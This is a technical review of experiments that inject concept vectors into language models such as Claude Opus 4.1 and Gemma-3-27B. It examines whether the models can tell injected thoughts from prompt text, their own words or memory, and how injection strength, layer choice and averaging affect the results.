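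These remarks resemble source monitoring. The one about secrecy is reasonable, because the prompt describes a researcher who may have secretly put something into the model's mind, and a model could easily get the idea of secrecy from that description.

But the experiment cannot verify such details, and the doubts could have other causes. The model is told in the prompt that half the trials are controls, so an uncertain tone would suit any answer, and human writing about introspection is full of such doubts. The injected vector was still active while the model wrote, so it may also have influenced the wording. A vector for secrecy, for example, might make any answer more guarded. The "secrecy" answer dwells on what stays "unexamined or unspoken", and the "poetry" answer compares the thought to a whisper and a breeze.

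To test whether such doubts carry information, an experimenter would need trials in which the model really does infer the concept. Suppose that a prompt says that Ana's father has a brother named Tom. The word "uncle" does not appear, but the model can infer it, and changing "brother" to "dentist" should remove it. The experiment would have four conditions:

- The prompt says "brother", and there is no injection.
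- The prompt says "dentist", and the experimenter injects "uncle".
- The prompt says "dentist", and there is no injection.
- The prompt says "brother", and the experimenter also injects "uncle".

The model would then say whether it had read the concept, worked it out, received it through an injection, or not thought of it at all. If its doubts are informative, it should choose "worked it out" more often when the prompt supports the inference than when the concept comes only from the injection. The experimenter should match how strongly the activations represent "uncle" in the first two conditions and stop injecting before the model answers.

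Another approach is to have the model produce a thought deliberately. Lindsey asked models to copy a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". Their activations represented the word more strongly than when he told them not to think about it, even though both prompts contained the word. In Opus 4.1, this representation faded to its normal level by the last layer, so it would have had little direct effect on the words the model wrote.

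Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues found something similar when Gemma wrote a fixed sentence about a picture. At layers 37 to 61, the model represented 95–99% of concepts more strongly when told to imagine them than when told not to think about them. Neither study tested whether the model could tell such deliberate thoughts from injected ones of the same strength, which an experimenter could do by asking it which kind it had.

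### Recognizing its own words in a conversation

The prefill tests concern words in the model's own turn. A simpler question is whether a model can distinguish its own words from the user's. Ranjan and colleagues found that six models always recognized their own words when asked right away, but usually attributed them to the user when asked later. The study used only text, so it does not show how well models would identify injected content, but it shows how much the result depends on the conversation.

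The user supplied either a pair of words, the second of which the model had to copy, or only the first word, in which case the model had to come up with the second. The model also rated how related the words were, said whether the second word was external or internal, and gave its confidence. In the first experiment, it did this either in one reply or over four turns.

The models were less consistent on the user's words than on their own. Llama 3.3 70B attributed 94.4% of them correctly in a single reply and 100% over four turns. Gemma 3 12B attributed only 47.9% correctly over four turns, about the same as guessing.

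The best predictor of these errors was misreading, in which the model wrote a different word instead of copying the user's. Among the models with reliable estimates, the predicted accuracy on correctly copied words was about 91% or higher. Misreading also makes the question hard to score. If the user supplied "sugar" and the model wrote "honey", the model would be right to say that "honey" was its own word, but the experiment would count this as a source error.

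Misreading does not explain every error. Spreading the task over four turns cut the share of the user's words that Gemma 3 12B misread from 63% to 10%, but the model's accuracy on the words it copied correctly fell from 100% to 53.5%.

In the second experiment, the models worked through 10 or 20 pairs before they had to identify any sources. When they got no feedback, their lower accuracy on their own words mostly reflected a bias toward crediting the user. They credited the user with 76% of the user's words and 62% of their own, or 69% overall. Crediting the user at random at that rate would have given 69% accuracy on the user's words and 31% on their own. Their actual scores, 76% and 38%, were only about 7 percentage points higher. Llama 3.3 70B was an exception and distinguished the sources well.

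Misreading mattered less here, since the models were right about only 79% of the user's words even when they had copied them correctly. The earlier pairs were in the same conversation, so a model could in principle look back at them, but it had to find the right pair among many similar ones. Ranjan and colleagues also left the maximum context length at their software's default, so the model may have lost access to the earliest pairs if a conversation exceeded that length.

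When the models received feedback after each answer, their accuracy was about 57% for both sources. Feedback therefore removed the bias but left average accuracy about the same. The effect differed between models. With 20 interactions per conversation, Llama 3.3 70B improved slightly, while Gemma 3 12B began to choose the wrong source more often than the right one.

Newer models also have trouble recognizing text that someone has inserted into their own turns. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted arguments that contradicted a model's usual preferences, such as its preference for indie games over blockbusters. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 recognized 9–35% of these insertions, depending on where they were, and never denied writing text that was its own. A fluent argument about games is presumably harder to spot than a random word after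 a sentence about a clock. Whether models flagged an insertion depended mainly on differences in writing style, which a model can recognize from the transcript without access to an earlier intention.

### A remembered fact against a false statement

A model's memory that Paris is the capital of France can conflict with a prompt that gives the capital as New York. Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) studied such conflicts in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*. They call both answers "beliefs", meaning concepts that are represented in the activations and guide the response, whether or not the model treats them as true.

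To measure how dominant each belief is, they let the model reason about the question and record its activations. They insert each activation into a separate run of the same model, in place of the last word of "Sure, I'll tell you about x", and check whether the resulting text mentions Paris or New York. Belief dominance is the share of activations that produce a given answer:

BD(Paris) = activations that produce "Paris" / activations tested

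If 90 of 200 activations produce "Paris" and 20 produce "New York", the scores are 0.45 and 0.10, and memory leads by 0.35.

The measure responds to the prompt as expected. A false statement in the prompt lowered the remembered answer's median lead from 0.45 to −0.35 in Gemma-3-27B and from 0.61 to 0.21 in Llama 3.3 70B, where the remembered answer still led. A false statement attributed to the Encyclopaedia Britannica had more influence than one attributed to an anonymous Reddit post.

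Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues then tested whether the models could report these scores. They divided the scores into low, medium and high, gave each model 30 labeled examples without explaining the labels, and asked it to label new questions. Both models did better than the 33% expected from guessing, and each predicted its own scores better than the other model's when the two models' scores differed.

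Singh and colleagues argue that this does not require access to internal states. They trained simple classifiers using only the input embeddings of the question's subject and the false answer ("France" and "New York" in this example). Input embeddings are the vectors that tokens have before the first layer processes them. The table gives the percentage of labels that each classifier predicted correctly.

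| Model | Belief | Model's own report | Classifier with two words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Remembered answer | 46 | 50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | False answer | 54 | 55 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Remembered answer | 48 | 57 |
| Gemma-3-27B | False answer | 42 | 50 |

The comparison is not entirely even, because the classifiers could learn from up to 450 examples and the models had only 30. It still shows that the words alone contain enough information to match the models' performance. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifiers use how common the names are, since models remember facts about common names better. A model could use the same clue without monitoring its beliefs.

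Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also ran an injection test that left the text unchanged. They injected an activation representing the false answer while Gemma read the question. Gemma then rated the false answer's dominance as high in 47% of cases, up from 17%, and the remembered answer's dominance as high in 23%, down from 35%. Injecting an unrelated belief changed little, which rules out a reaction to any disturbance.

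The injection therefore affected the report through the model's activations. But Singh and colleagues point out that a model estimating dominance from the two names would also change its estimate if an injection made one name more prominent. So the result shows that the report depends on the representation of New York, but not that the model is monitoring that representation.

A more basic limitation for source attribution is that the models only rated how dominant each belief was. They never had to say that Paris came from memory or New York from the prompt. Injecting "New York" raised the same rating that a convincing false statement would be expected to raise. A direct test would inject "New York" when the prompt makes no claim about the capital, then ask the model whether that answer came from the prompt, from memory or from outside.

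### Which sources researchers have compared

The table lists the comparisons by whether the experimenters changed the model's activations or only its input.

| Sources compared | Activations changed | Only text or images changed |
|---|---|---|
| Injected concept and prompt text | Yes, with source questions | – |
| Injected concept and image | Yes, with source questions | – |
| Intended word and prefilled word | Yes, with source questions | Yes |
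| Model's own words and user's words | No | Yes |
| Memory and prompt text | Yes, but the model rated only how dominant each answer was | Yes |
| Injected concept and the model's own inference | Only in transcripts where the model raised the question itself | – |
| Injected concept and memory | No direct test | – |

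## Designing a test across injection strengths

A test of source attribution needs more than one injection strength, but researchers usually look for the strength at which a model performs best and report its accuracy there. At a single strength, injected concepts may be stronger or weaker than concepts that come from the text. A model that detects only how strong a concept is could then appear to know its source. Varying the injection strength exposes this shortcut, because the model's answer would change even though the source stayed the same.

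### How people use strength to judge what is real

Psychologists have tested people for the same shortcut. In 1910, Mary Cheves West Perky asked people to look at a spot on a glass screen and imagine an object there, such as a tomato or a banana. Burnett (2024), in *The Eye and the Mind*, describes how, once the person reported an image, assistants in a hidden room projected a faint colored shape of the same object and slowly brightened it. Perky had measured beforehand how bright the shapes had to be for people to see them. Even above that level, every participant believed that the object was imaginary, except when a noise or stray light revealed the projector. The projections still influenced what they reported. Some were surprised that their banana was upright, when they had meant to imagine one lying down.

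Other researchers had trouble repeating this result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Perky Experiment*, the psychologist Sydney Segal's participants noticed the projections at first, and she reproduced the effect only after getting them to relax. She concluded that imagining an object makes people worse at seeing faint things, not that people can't tell mental images from faint sights. Burnett thinks this interference explains only part of Perky's result.

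Dijkstra and Fleming ran a larger version online. They gave each person only one critical trial, because people who know that a real stimulus may appear start to look for it. The 272 participants imagined a grating, a pattern of tilted stripes, while they watched visual noise. On the tenth trial, a real grating slowly appeared in the noise. When its tilt matched the one they were imagining, 41% judged it real, compared with 25% when the tilts differed. In the matching group, those who judged it real also rated their imagery as more vivid than the others did (3.1 against 2.2 on a five-point scale). In a second experiment no grating appeared, and people who wrongly reported one again had more vivid imagery.

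Dijkstra and Fleming compared these results with three models. The results fit the one in which imagined and perceived signals add up, and people call the combined signal real if it exceeds a threshold. If people instead kept imagination and perception apart, matching tilts would make no difference. If the intention to imagine a grating made people discount a real one, as Perky's results suggest, a match should make them less likely to call the grating real. The combined-signal model predicts that people could not distinguish strong enough imagery from perception.

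Perky's participants made the opposite mistake and took something real for imagination. Dijkstra and Fleming suggest that her result may have been a fluke of a small sample, or that the threshold depends on people's expectations. Few people in 1910 had reason to suspect a hidden projector, so they may have needed a much stronger signal before they called it real.

Strength is probably not the only clue. Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026), in *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*, consider whether people could instead recognize imagination by the mental control it requires. They point out that some images come to mind without effort, and that people also exert control over perception when they direct their attention. They conclude that people must weigh several clues and adjust the weights to the task. *Imagery*, a review of how mental images affect vision, uses "strength" for a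 mixture of vividness, plausibility, controllability and other properties. In an injection experiment, strength refers only to the size of the added vector, which is easier to define but still needs a suitable unit.

### Raw and relative strength

A raw injection adds αv to the activation h, where v is the concept vector as extracted. The size of the disturbance depends on the lengths of both v and h, which grow at different rates through the network. In Gemma-3-27B, concept vectors are 20 times as long at layer 41 as at layer 21, while activations are about 3 times as long.

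Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues correct for this with the formula

h' = h + α‖h‖v

Here v has a length of 1 and ‖h‖ is the length of the activation at that token, so α is the relative strength. To convert a raw strength to a relative one, multiply it by the length of the original concept vector and divide by the length of the activation. For a raw strength of 4 at layer 37 of Gemma, this gives

4 × 4,064 / 51,617 ≈ 0.31

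and at layer 21 it gives

4 × 289 / 16,343 ≈ 0.07

The same raw strength therefore causes a disturbance more than four times as large at layer 37. The table gives the conversion for five layers, using average lengths that Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues measured.

| Layer | Length of concept vector | Length of activation | Relative strength of raw 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 289 | 16,343 | 0.07 |
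| 29 | 1,242 | 47,856 | 0.10 |
| 33 | 2,394 | 45,314 | 0.21 |
| 37 | 4,064 | 51,617 | 0.31 |
| 41 | 5,784 | 51,138 | 0.45 |

Comparing these layers at a raw strength of 4 also means comparing different relative strengths. If Gemma responded best to a relative strength of 0.2 at every layer, layer 33 would look special when it was not. Lindsey compared the layers of Claude Opus 4.1 at a raw strength of 2, so the peak he found about two thirds of the way through the model could partly reflect the lengths of his vectors. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues varied the layer and the relative strength separately in Gemma and still found a peak about 60% of the way through, which suggests that vector length is not the whole explanation.

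The conversion also lets us compare studies. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, injected concepts at layer 37 of the same model with raw strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8, which correspond to relative strengths of about 0.08, 0.16, 0.31 and 0.63. Their best raw strength, 4, is about 1.6 times the best relative strength of Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues, 0.2, when both are measured on the relative scale, although the reported numbers differ by a factor of 20.

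Such conversions between studies are approximate because the length of a concept vector depends on the baseline words. In the earlier three-number example, the bread activation was (4, 1, 5), and subtracting the baseline of chairs and rivers left a vector of length 5. If the baseline words were toast and cake, with an average of (3, 1, 4), the vector would be (1, 0, 1), with a length of only 1.4, because bread has more in common with other foods. A raw strength of 2 would then add a vector of length 2.8 instead of 10. Relative strength corrects for this difference, but the two vectors still point in slightly different directions, so researchers should publish their baseline words.

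Injections of equal relative strength can have different effects, especially in different models. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues needed a relative strength about five times as large in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as in Gemma. They attribute this to a few very large numbers in Gemma's activations, which the Qwen model lacks. For example, an activation of (100, 3, 4) has a length of about 100, so an injection at strength 0.2 has a length of 20. If the injection affects only the last two numbers, which have a combined length of 5, it is four times as large as that part of the activation. It would help to report the injection's effect alongside its strength, such as how often the model says the concept word under the same injection when nobody asks about injected thoughts.

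### Setting up the sweep

Experimenters should choose the layer and token positions before the sweep, using concepts they will not use again. Otherwise they may pick a setting that happened to do well on their test concepts. When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues searched seven layers and five strengths, Gemma's rate of clean reports at the best setting was 38% on the search concepts and 33% on the held-out ones. The gap could be chance, but selection tends to produce gaps in this direction. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* used a separate set of words for calibration and chose the weaker injection where settings remained tied.

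Skipping the search and using one setting for everything is also risky. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, a 32-billion-parameter model correctly located 37.7% of injections at a setting the researchers had fixed for their comparison, but 89.6% at its best setting. A test of attribution should probably use the layer where the model most often names the concept, regardless of source. Choosing the layer with the most correct attributions would favor the result that the experiment is meant to test.

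The token positions need to stay the same across strengths because injecting at more tokens can change the result even at the same strength. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues normally began injecting at the start of Gemma's answer. When they began at the question instead, which added about 60 tokens, the model reported the injected concept as visible in 6.0% of trials at layer 37, down from 22.7%. Its detection rate also fell from 44.7% to 34.7%.

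Next, the experimenters cross strength with source. For the concept "sushi", there are four kinds of trial:

| Source | Prompt | Activations | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Has nothing to do with sushi | Unchanged | No unusual concept |
| Injected | Has nothing to do with sushi | Sushi vector added | Injected |
| Text-suggested | Brings up sushi | Unchanged | Input |
| Both | Brings up sushi | Sushi vector added | Injected and input |

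The text also needs several strengths, from a passing mention of sushi to an order to talk about nothing else. To match a prompt with an injection, the experimenters can measure the component of the activations along the sushi vector just before the model answers. Five injection strengths (0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4) and three versions of the text (no sushi, a mention and an order) make 15 combinations, so testing 150 concepts would take 2,250 trials for each model and prompt. This is practical because a model doesn't remember earlier trials if each one starts a new conversation, whereas Dijkstra and Fleming could use each person only once.

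The model may report no unusual concept, an injected concept, a concept from the input, or a thought of its own, or it may give an incoherent answer. Experimenters should record these five outcomes separately. The model's own thoughts include associations, such as "loyalty" for a picture of a dog. When a trial has both an injected concept and one from the input, the model must be able to choose more than one answer.

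The test needs a separate score for whether the model names the right concept. Macar and colleagues measured naming on its own by starting the model's answer with a statement that it had detected an injected thought, then letting the model complete the sentence. Repeating this at each injection strength would show whether a model that denies an injection can still name the concept.

The test should include the usual controls, random directions and unrelated questions, at every strength. Lindsey found that Opus 4.1 reported random vectors only when they had the length of a concept vector at strength 8, four times the strength he used for most of his tests. A control run only at the usual strength would have missed this. At high enough strengths, the model's answers to unrelated yes-or-no questions also became incoherent.

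### Three ways attribution could change with strength

A sweep across injection strengths can distinguish between three explanations of a model's answers. Each makes a different prediction about the trials where the model reports the concept, whether or not it names the right source.

The first explanation is that the model uses a single scale of evidence with two cut-offs. A weak concept goes unreported, a stronger one seems like an injected thought, and a very strong one seems like part of the input. The model notices more injections as their strength increases, but attributes fewer of them correctly.

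The model might also have a separate signal for source. Strength would then determine whether it notices a concept, but it would attribute the concepts it notices about equally well at any strength. *Relationship Between Item and Source Memory* describes a similar account of human memory, in which a memory varies along several dimensions and people use different ones to judge whether they recognize an item and where it came from. Attribution might instead improve with strength. Tanyas, Liss and Kuhlmann (2024) explain in *Information accumulation on the item versus source test of source monitoring* that psychologists think people need more complete information to attribute an item to a source than to recognize it. A model that has only just noticed a concept might therefore guess at its source.

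Finally, strong injections may impair the model as a whole. In that case, its ability to name concepts, attribute them, follow the answer format and answer unrelated questions should decline together.

The rate of correct reports could fall as injection strength rises because the model is breaking down, or because it judges source on a single scale and takes a strong enough thought for input. When Lindsey injected "dust" at high strength, Opus 4.1 claimed that there was "a faint, almost insignificant speck of dust". The model may have mistaken a strong thought for something it perceived, or it may no longer have been answering the question. If there is a single scale, answers that were "injected" at lower strengths should become "input", while the model still handles unrelated questions normally. If the model is breaking down, many of those answers should become incoherent or name the wrong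 concept.

The experimenters can also test for a breakdown directly by putting sushi in the text and injecting random directions at increasing strengths. If the model stops attributing sushi to the text, disruption alone is enough to harm attribution.

Some evidence suggests that models have the graded information that a single scale requires. Hahami and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B which of two sentences had received the stronger injection. They tested each pair twice, swapping the strengths to cancel out any preference for one position, and counted the pair as correct only if the model was right both times. The model was more accurate when the raw strengths were 3 and 7 than when they were 3 and 5. This shows that its answers can depend on strength, but not that it uses strength to judge a concept's source.

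### A toy model of the single scale

A toy model with invented numbers shows what a single scale of evidence would look like in the data. Suppose an injection of relative strength α produces evidence that is normally distributed across trials, with a mean of 15α and a standard deviation of 1. The language model reports nothing if the evidence is below 2, "injected" if it is between 2 and 4, and "input" if it is above 4.

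At α = 0.2, the mean is 3, so each cut-off is one standard deviation away. In a normal distribution, 68% of values lie within one standard deviation of the mean and 16% lie above that range, so the model answers "injected" in 68% of trials and "input" in 16%. It therefore detects the concept in 84% of trials and identifies the source correctly in 68/84, or 81%, of those. The same calculation gives the other rows.

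| α | Mean evidence | Reports nothing | "Injected" | "Input" | Source accuracy among noticed trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 69% | 30% | 1% | 98% |
| 0.2 | 3.0 | 16% | 68% | 16% | 81% |
| 0.3 | 4.5 | 1% | 30% | 69% | 30% |
| 0.4 | 6.0 | 0% | 2% | 98% | 2% |

The model answers "injected" equally often at injection strengths 0.1 and 0.3. At 0.1 it misses most injections but correctly attributes almost all of those it detects. At 0.3 it detects nearly all of them but wrongly attributes most to the input. An experimenter who recorded only the "injected" answers could not distinguish the two cases.

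With a separate source signal that is right 90% of the time, the same rates of noticing would give "injected" answers in 28%, 76%, 89% and 90% of trials. At strength 0.1, the 28% is almost the same as the 30% that the single scale predicts. The predictions differ clearly only at higher strengths, so a test with weak injections would do little to show which explanation is right.

In the trials with text, a model that uses a single scale should give the same answers for a sentence as for an injection at 0.2 if both produce the same amount of evidence, so it would call 68% of such sentences injected. If a trial combined the sentence and the injection and their evidence added up, the mean would be 6 and the model would answer "input" 98% of the time. A model with a separate source signal should usually attribute the sentence to the input, and it should report both sources on combined trials.

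The cut-offs may also depend on the prompt, much as the human threshold seems to depend on expectations. If a different wording lowered the upper cut-off from 4 to 3, "injected" answers at α = 0.2 would fall from 68% to 34% and "input" answers would rise from 16% to 50%, though the evidence is the same. Over a full sweep, the "input" curve would move toward weaker injections by about 0.07 but keep its shape. Experimenters should therefore keep the wording fixed during a sweep and repeat the whole sweep to test another prompt.

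### Averaging over concepts

An average over many concepts can make sudden changes look gradual. Suppose a model always detects a concept at or above a certain strength and never below it, and ten concepts have thresholds of 0.04, 0.08 and so on up to 0.40. The average detection rate would be 20% at a strength of 0.1, 50% at 0.2, 70% at 0.3 and 100% at 0.4. The average seems to rise smoothly, although the detection rate for each concept jumps from 0% to 100% at its threshold.

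Averaging across concepts can also hide successes. Suppose the model first notices each concept at some strength and starts attributing it to the input at twice that strength. Between those two strengths, the model is always right about the source. But this range differs between concepts, and if no single strength falls within the range for more than half of them, average accuracy will be at most 50% at every strength.

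Concepts differ greatly in how often a model detects them, even at the same injection strength. Macar and colleagues injected 500 concepts into Gemma-3-27B at the same layer and raw strength, then split them into two groups by detection rate. The average rate was 66.1% for the 242 concepts in the upper group and 8.8% for the 258 in the lower group, so the overall average of about 37% describes neither group well.

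Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues sampled five answers for each of 150 concepts, and Gemma gave a clean report in 32.1% of them. If every answer had the same 32.1% chance, Gemma should have given at least one clean report for about 128 concepts. If it always gave clean reports for some concepts and never for the rest, the number would be about 48. The actual number was 70, so most of the variation seems to be between concepts rather than between repeated answers about the same concept.

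Experimenters can avoid these problems by sampling several answers per concept at each strength and estimating a separate threshold for each concept. They can then show how the thresholds are distributed, or line up the curves at their thresholds before averaging them.

### Incoherent answers and guesses

If experimenters drop incoherent answers, they may remove the trials in which the injection had the strongest effect. Suppose the toy model's answer becomes garbled whenever the evidence exceeds 5. At α = 0.4, this happens in 84% of trials, so only about 24 of 150 answers would remain. Of the remaining answers, 14% are "injected", compared with 2% of all answers if none were garbled. The model therefore seems seven times as good at attribution, because the remaining trials are those where the injection happened to have the weakest effect.

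Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues avoid this bias by counting incoherent answers as failures, but their success rate then falls both when the model misattributes the concept and when it can't complete the form. They mark settings where fewer than half of the answers had the right format, which helps. The safest approach is to publish the share of incoherent answers at each strength and to draw no conclusions about attribution where that share is large.

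Guesses can distort source accuracy among noticed trials even when all the answers are coherent. Cooper, Greve and Henson (2017), in *Assumptions behind scoring source versus item memory*, warn that this kind of score still depends on how many items people recognize and how often they guess. For example, suppose a model always knows the source of an injection it really notices, but when it notices nothing, it still claims to notice something a quarter of the time and picks one of two sources at random. Those guesses would lower its source accuracy among the trials counted as noticed.

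If the model notices 20 of 100 weak injections and guesses on 20 of the rest, about 10 of those guesses are right, so its apparent source accuracy is 30/40, or 75%. If it notices 80 of 100 strong injections and guesses on only 5 of the rest, its apparent accuracy is about 97%. Attribution seems to improve with strength, but only the share of guesses has changed. Trials with no injection and no suggestive text show how often the model guesses, and requiring it to name the right concept removes most lucky answers.

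Cooper and colleagues recommend statistical models that estimate recognition, source memory and guessing separately. But they found that two such models led to different conclusions about how age and brain damage affect memory, so experimenters should state their assumptions.

### What 150 concepts can show

With one answer for each of 150 concepts, a measured rate of 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 8 percentage points. If an outcome never occurs, its true rate could still be as high as about 2%. These margins are small enough to distinguish a single scale from a separate source signal at strengths of 0.3 and 0.4, where the toy models differ by more than 50 points, but too large to show exactly where a curve peaks.

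Source accuracy is measured least precisely at low strengths, where a model has only just begun to detect injections, because it uses only the trials in which the model detects one. At α = 0.1, the toy model detects about 46 of 150 injections. An accuracy of 50% among those would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

More answers per concept reduce this uncertainty only a little, because answers about the same concept tend to agree. Testing new concepts adds more information than repeating trials. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues found a rate of 32.1% with five answers per concept, with a 95% interval of 26.0% to 39.2%, or about 6.6 points either way. With one answer per concept, the margin would have been about 7.5 points. If all 750 answers had been independent, it would have been about 3.3.

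To compare two strengths, experimenters should use the same concepts at both and count how many change from one outcome to another. If 30 concepts move from "injected" to "input" and only 5 move the other way, that is strong evidence of a change in attribution, even if the "injected" rate falls by only 17 percentage points.

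## What happened when injections were made stronger

Claude Opus 4.1 reported injected concepts most successfully at strengths of 2 and 4, measured on the raw scale, when Lindsey injected them about two thirds of the way through the model. At low strengths, it usually reported detecting nothing. At higher strengths, it showed what he calls "brain damage". It made odd claims about its surroundings, responded as if it were someone else, or ignored the question, and at high enough strengths its text became garbled.

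These changes happened at different strengths for different concepts, and some concepts went unnoticed at strengths that were enough for others. Lindsey illustrates the failures at high strength with single answers, which show that these failures can happen but not how often.

### A speck of dust

The answer about dust looks most like a change in source attribution. At strength 2, Opus 4.1 said dust felt "artificially prominent" and concluded that it was probably an injected thought. At high strength, the model said there was a faint speck of dust. It described the same injected concept first as a thought given to it, and then as something really there.

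This would be source misattribution if the model had come to believe the dust was real, but one transcript can't establish that. The prompt contained only text, so the model had nothing to look at, and "a faint speck" could be a figurative description of a faint thought. The vector also makes the model more likely to write about dust, which could produce the sentence without any such belief.

Sensory language can also accompany a correct report. In an example from *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Gemma-3-27B received an injection of "garlic" at layer 37 and raw strength 4. Its response identified an injected thought about garlic and included the sentence "I can practically smell it!" A grader who looked only for words about perception would have counted this response as a mistake.

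Lindsey's other examples at high strength don't involve perception. Injecting "vegetables" produced the statement that "fruits and vegetables are good for me", which he interprets as a loss of identity, since the model doesn't eat. Injecting "poetry" produced a remark about poetry that didn't answer the question. Perhaps a strong injection just makes the model write about the concept in whatever way comes most naturally, and for dust that is a statement about the surroundings.

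### From an injected thought to a visible object

To show that the source a model names changes with injection strength, an experimenter has to ask about both sources on every trial and count the answers at each strength. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues did this by varying the relative strength in their blank-image test of Gemma-3-27B at layer 37. They also varied it in their captioning test, for injections where the model writes.

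| Relative strength | Names the concept as seen in a blank image | Mentions the concept in a caption |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | – |
| 0.2 | 22.7% | 5% |
| 0.4 | 51% | 42% |

These results are the most direct evidence that injection strength affects the reported source. At a strength of 0.1, Gemma usually didn't detect the injection and never reported that the concept was visible. At 0.4, it reported this in about half of the trials, although the image was still blank. The captions changed in the same direction, even though the prompt for them didn't mention injected thoughts.

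Injection strengths of 0.4 and above can break the answer format, so the model may already have been impaired at those strengths. But malformed answers count as failures, so they could only lower the rate at which the concept appears as seen.

Steering is harder to rule out. SEEN is the first blank on the form, so a model steered strongly toward writing "airplane" might put the word there for that reason alone. Gemma still named the concept as seen in 17.3% of trials when SEEN came last, which is some evidence against this because it shows that the word doesn't always go into the first blank. But Gemma always denied an injection under that prompt, so the natural entry under THOUGHT was "none", and SEEN was the first blank where the word would fit.

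The captions don't show which explanation is right either. A caption that mentions an absent airplane is wrong about the picture, but Gemma did not have to choose between a thought and an object, and steering makes a word more likely in almost any text. Adding a field for an arbitrary word before SEEN and repeating the sweep could separate the explanations. If the concept moved to the new field, the original result would mostly reflect steering.

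The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the strength of the injection. With the introduction adapted from Lindsey, Gemma named the concept as something it saw about as often at strength 0.2 as it did with the standard prompt at 0.4. The strength at which Gemma starts to report an injected thought as something it sees therefore depends partly on the prompt.

### How detection rises in Gemma

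Most strength sweeps test only whether the model detects an injected thought and can name it, not whether it can tell where the concept came from. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tested three versions of Gemma-3-27B at layer 37, using text-only prompts and raw strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8.

The ordinary version of the model, trained as an assistant, detected 10.8% of injections at strength 2 and about 38% at strength 4, with no false alarms. At strength 2, it both detected the injection and correctly named the concept in only 4.6% of trials. It did best overall at strength 4.

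The base version showed no such rise as injections got stronger, because its answers did not depend on whether there was an injection. It reported an injection in 42.3% of trials that had none, and in 39.5–41.7% of trials with injections of strength 4 or less.

For the third version, the researchers removed a direction in the activations that leads the model to refuse harmful requests, because they suspected that refusal training also teaches models to deny having thoughts. This version became less coherent at higher strengths, so the researchers focused on strength 2, where it detected 63.8% of injections and both detected and named 24.1%. Its false-alarm rate rose from 0% to 7.3%.

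The ordinary version missed most injections at strength 2, but the same model with one direction removed reported nearly two thirds of them. A detection curve therefore depends on how readily the model answers "yes" as well as on how much information it has. When an injection seems too weak to detect, the model may have detected it without overcoming its tendency to deny having thoughts.

The prompt affects the curve too. Raw strengths of 2 and 4 correspond roughly to relative strengths of 0.16 and 0.31, so this text-only test would probably give a detection rate below 20% at a relative strength of 0.2. At that strength and the same layer, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues measured 44.7% with their three-field form and a blank image. Their concepts were also easier to picture, which may explain some of the difference. Neither curve gives a general detection threshold for Gemma.

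Stronger injections did not help the models that failed the image test. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues tested the five other models at three layers and two strengths, one twice the other, and began injecting at the question. Where they could make the comparison, none of these settings made a model name the concept more often than steering alone did. The models are therefore unlikely to have failed only because the injections were slightly too weak.

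### Losing coherence, and losing the evidence

Lederman and Mahowald ran the largest sweep, injecting 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B at 15 layers and five raw strengths from 3.5 to 6, and into Llama 3.1 405B at eight layers and nine raw strengths from 3 to 11. Both models became less coherent as the strength increased. Coherence also depended on the layer, with a sharp dip at layers 65–75 in Qwen and 50–60 in Llama. Qwen started detecting injections at lower raw strengths than Llama.

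Lederman and Mahowald calculated detection rates only from answers that were coherent or that denied any ability to introspect. For their main results, they used only the injection strengths at which at least 5% of answers were coherent at every layer and the detection rate reached at least 25% at the best layer. For Llama, those were strengths 7 to 10.

The first requirement is lenient. If only 5% of answers about 821 concepts were usable, that would leave about 41, and a detection rate of 25% would mean about 10 detected injections. Those 41 would also come from the trials that the injection disrupted least. Most settings probably had well over 5% usable answers.

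Another problem with removing incoherent answers is that graders may count a source error as incoherence. Lederman and Mahowald's grader had a separate category for hallucinations, including scenarios that were not in the question, and they left these answers out of the detection rates. An answer about a speck of dust would probably have been excluded.

The other two text-only studies have similar rules. Lindsey counts an answer as successful only if it is free of hallucinations. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, an answer such as "Yes, I detect a {word}" fails under the instructions for grading introspection because it suggests that the model is detecting a physical object.

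These rules make sense for a test of whether the model noticed a thought. But at the strengths where source errors may become common, the rules either group those errors with other failures or exclude them. The rate of successful reports would fall in the same way whether the model had begun to hallucinate objects or had stopped making sense. The researchers could learn more from the answers they already have by having a new grader separate claims about perception from garbled text. With text-only prompts, cases like the speck of dust would still be ambiguous, but a sharp increase in such claims across many concepts would be much better evidence than one example.

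### Why size isn't enough

Detection seems to depend on more than the length of the injected vector. Opus 4.1 reported only 9 of 100 random vectors, even when they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8. Lindsey also injected concept vectors with their signs reversed. At strength 4, Opus 4.1 detected these about as well as ordinary concept vectors, though the words it named followed no clear pattern.

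Reversing a vector preserves its length and keeps it on the same line in activation space. Opus 4.1 may therefore be sensitive to changes either way along lines that represent concepts. Gemma-3-27B showed a similar result. The researchers identified three directions in the vectors of often-detected concepts, after removing the main difference between those concepts and rarely detected ones. Gemma could detect changes either way along each one, but the effect of strength on the detection rate differed among the three.

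Injection strength clearly matters for a given set of concepts, but differences in vector length explain little of why Gemma detects one concept and misses another. At a fixed raw strength, a concept with a longer vector receives a larger injection. Across 500 concepts, vector length correlated only weakly with detection rate, at −0.15. The correlation changed to 0.16 when the researchers adjusted for the main difference between often-detected and rarely detected concepts.

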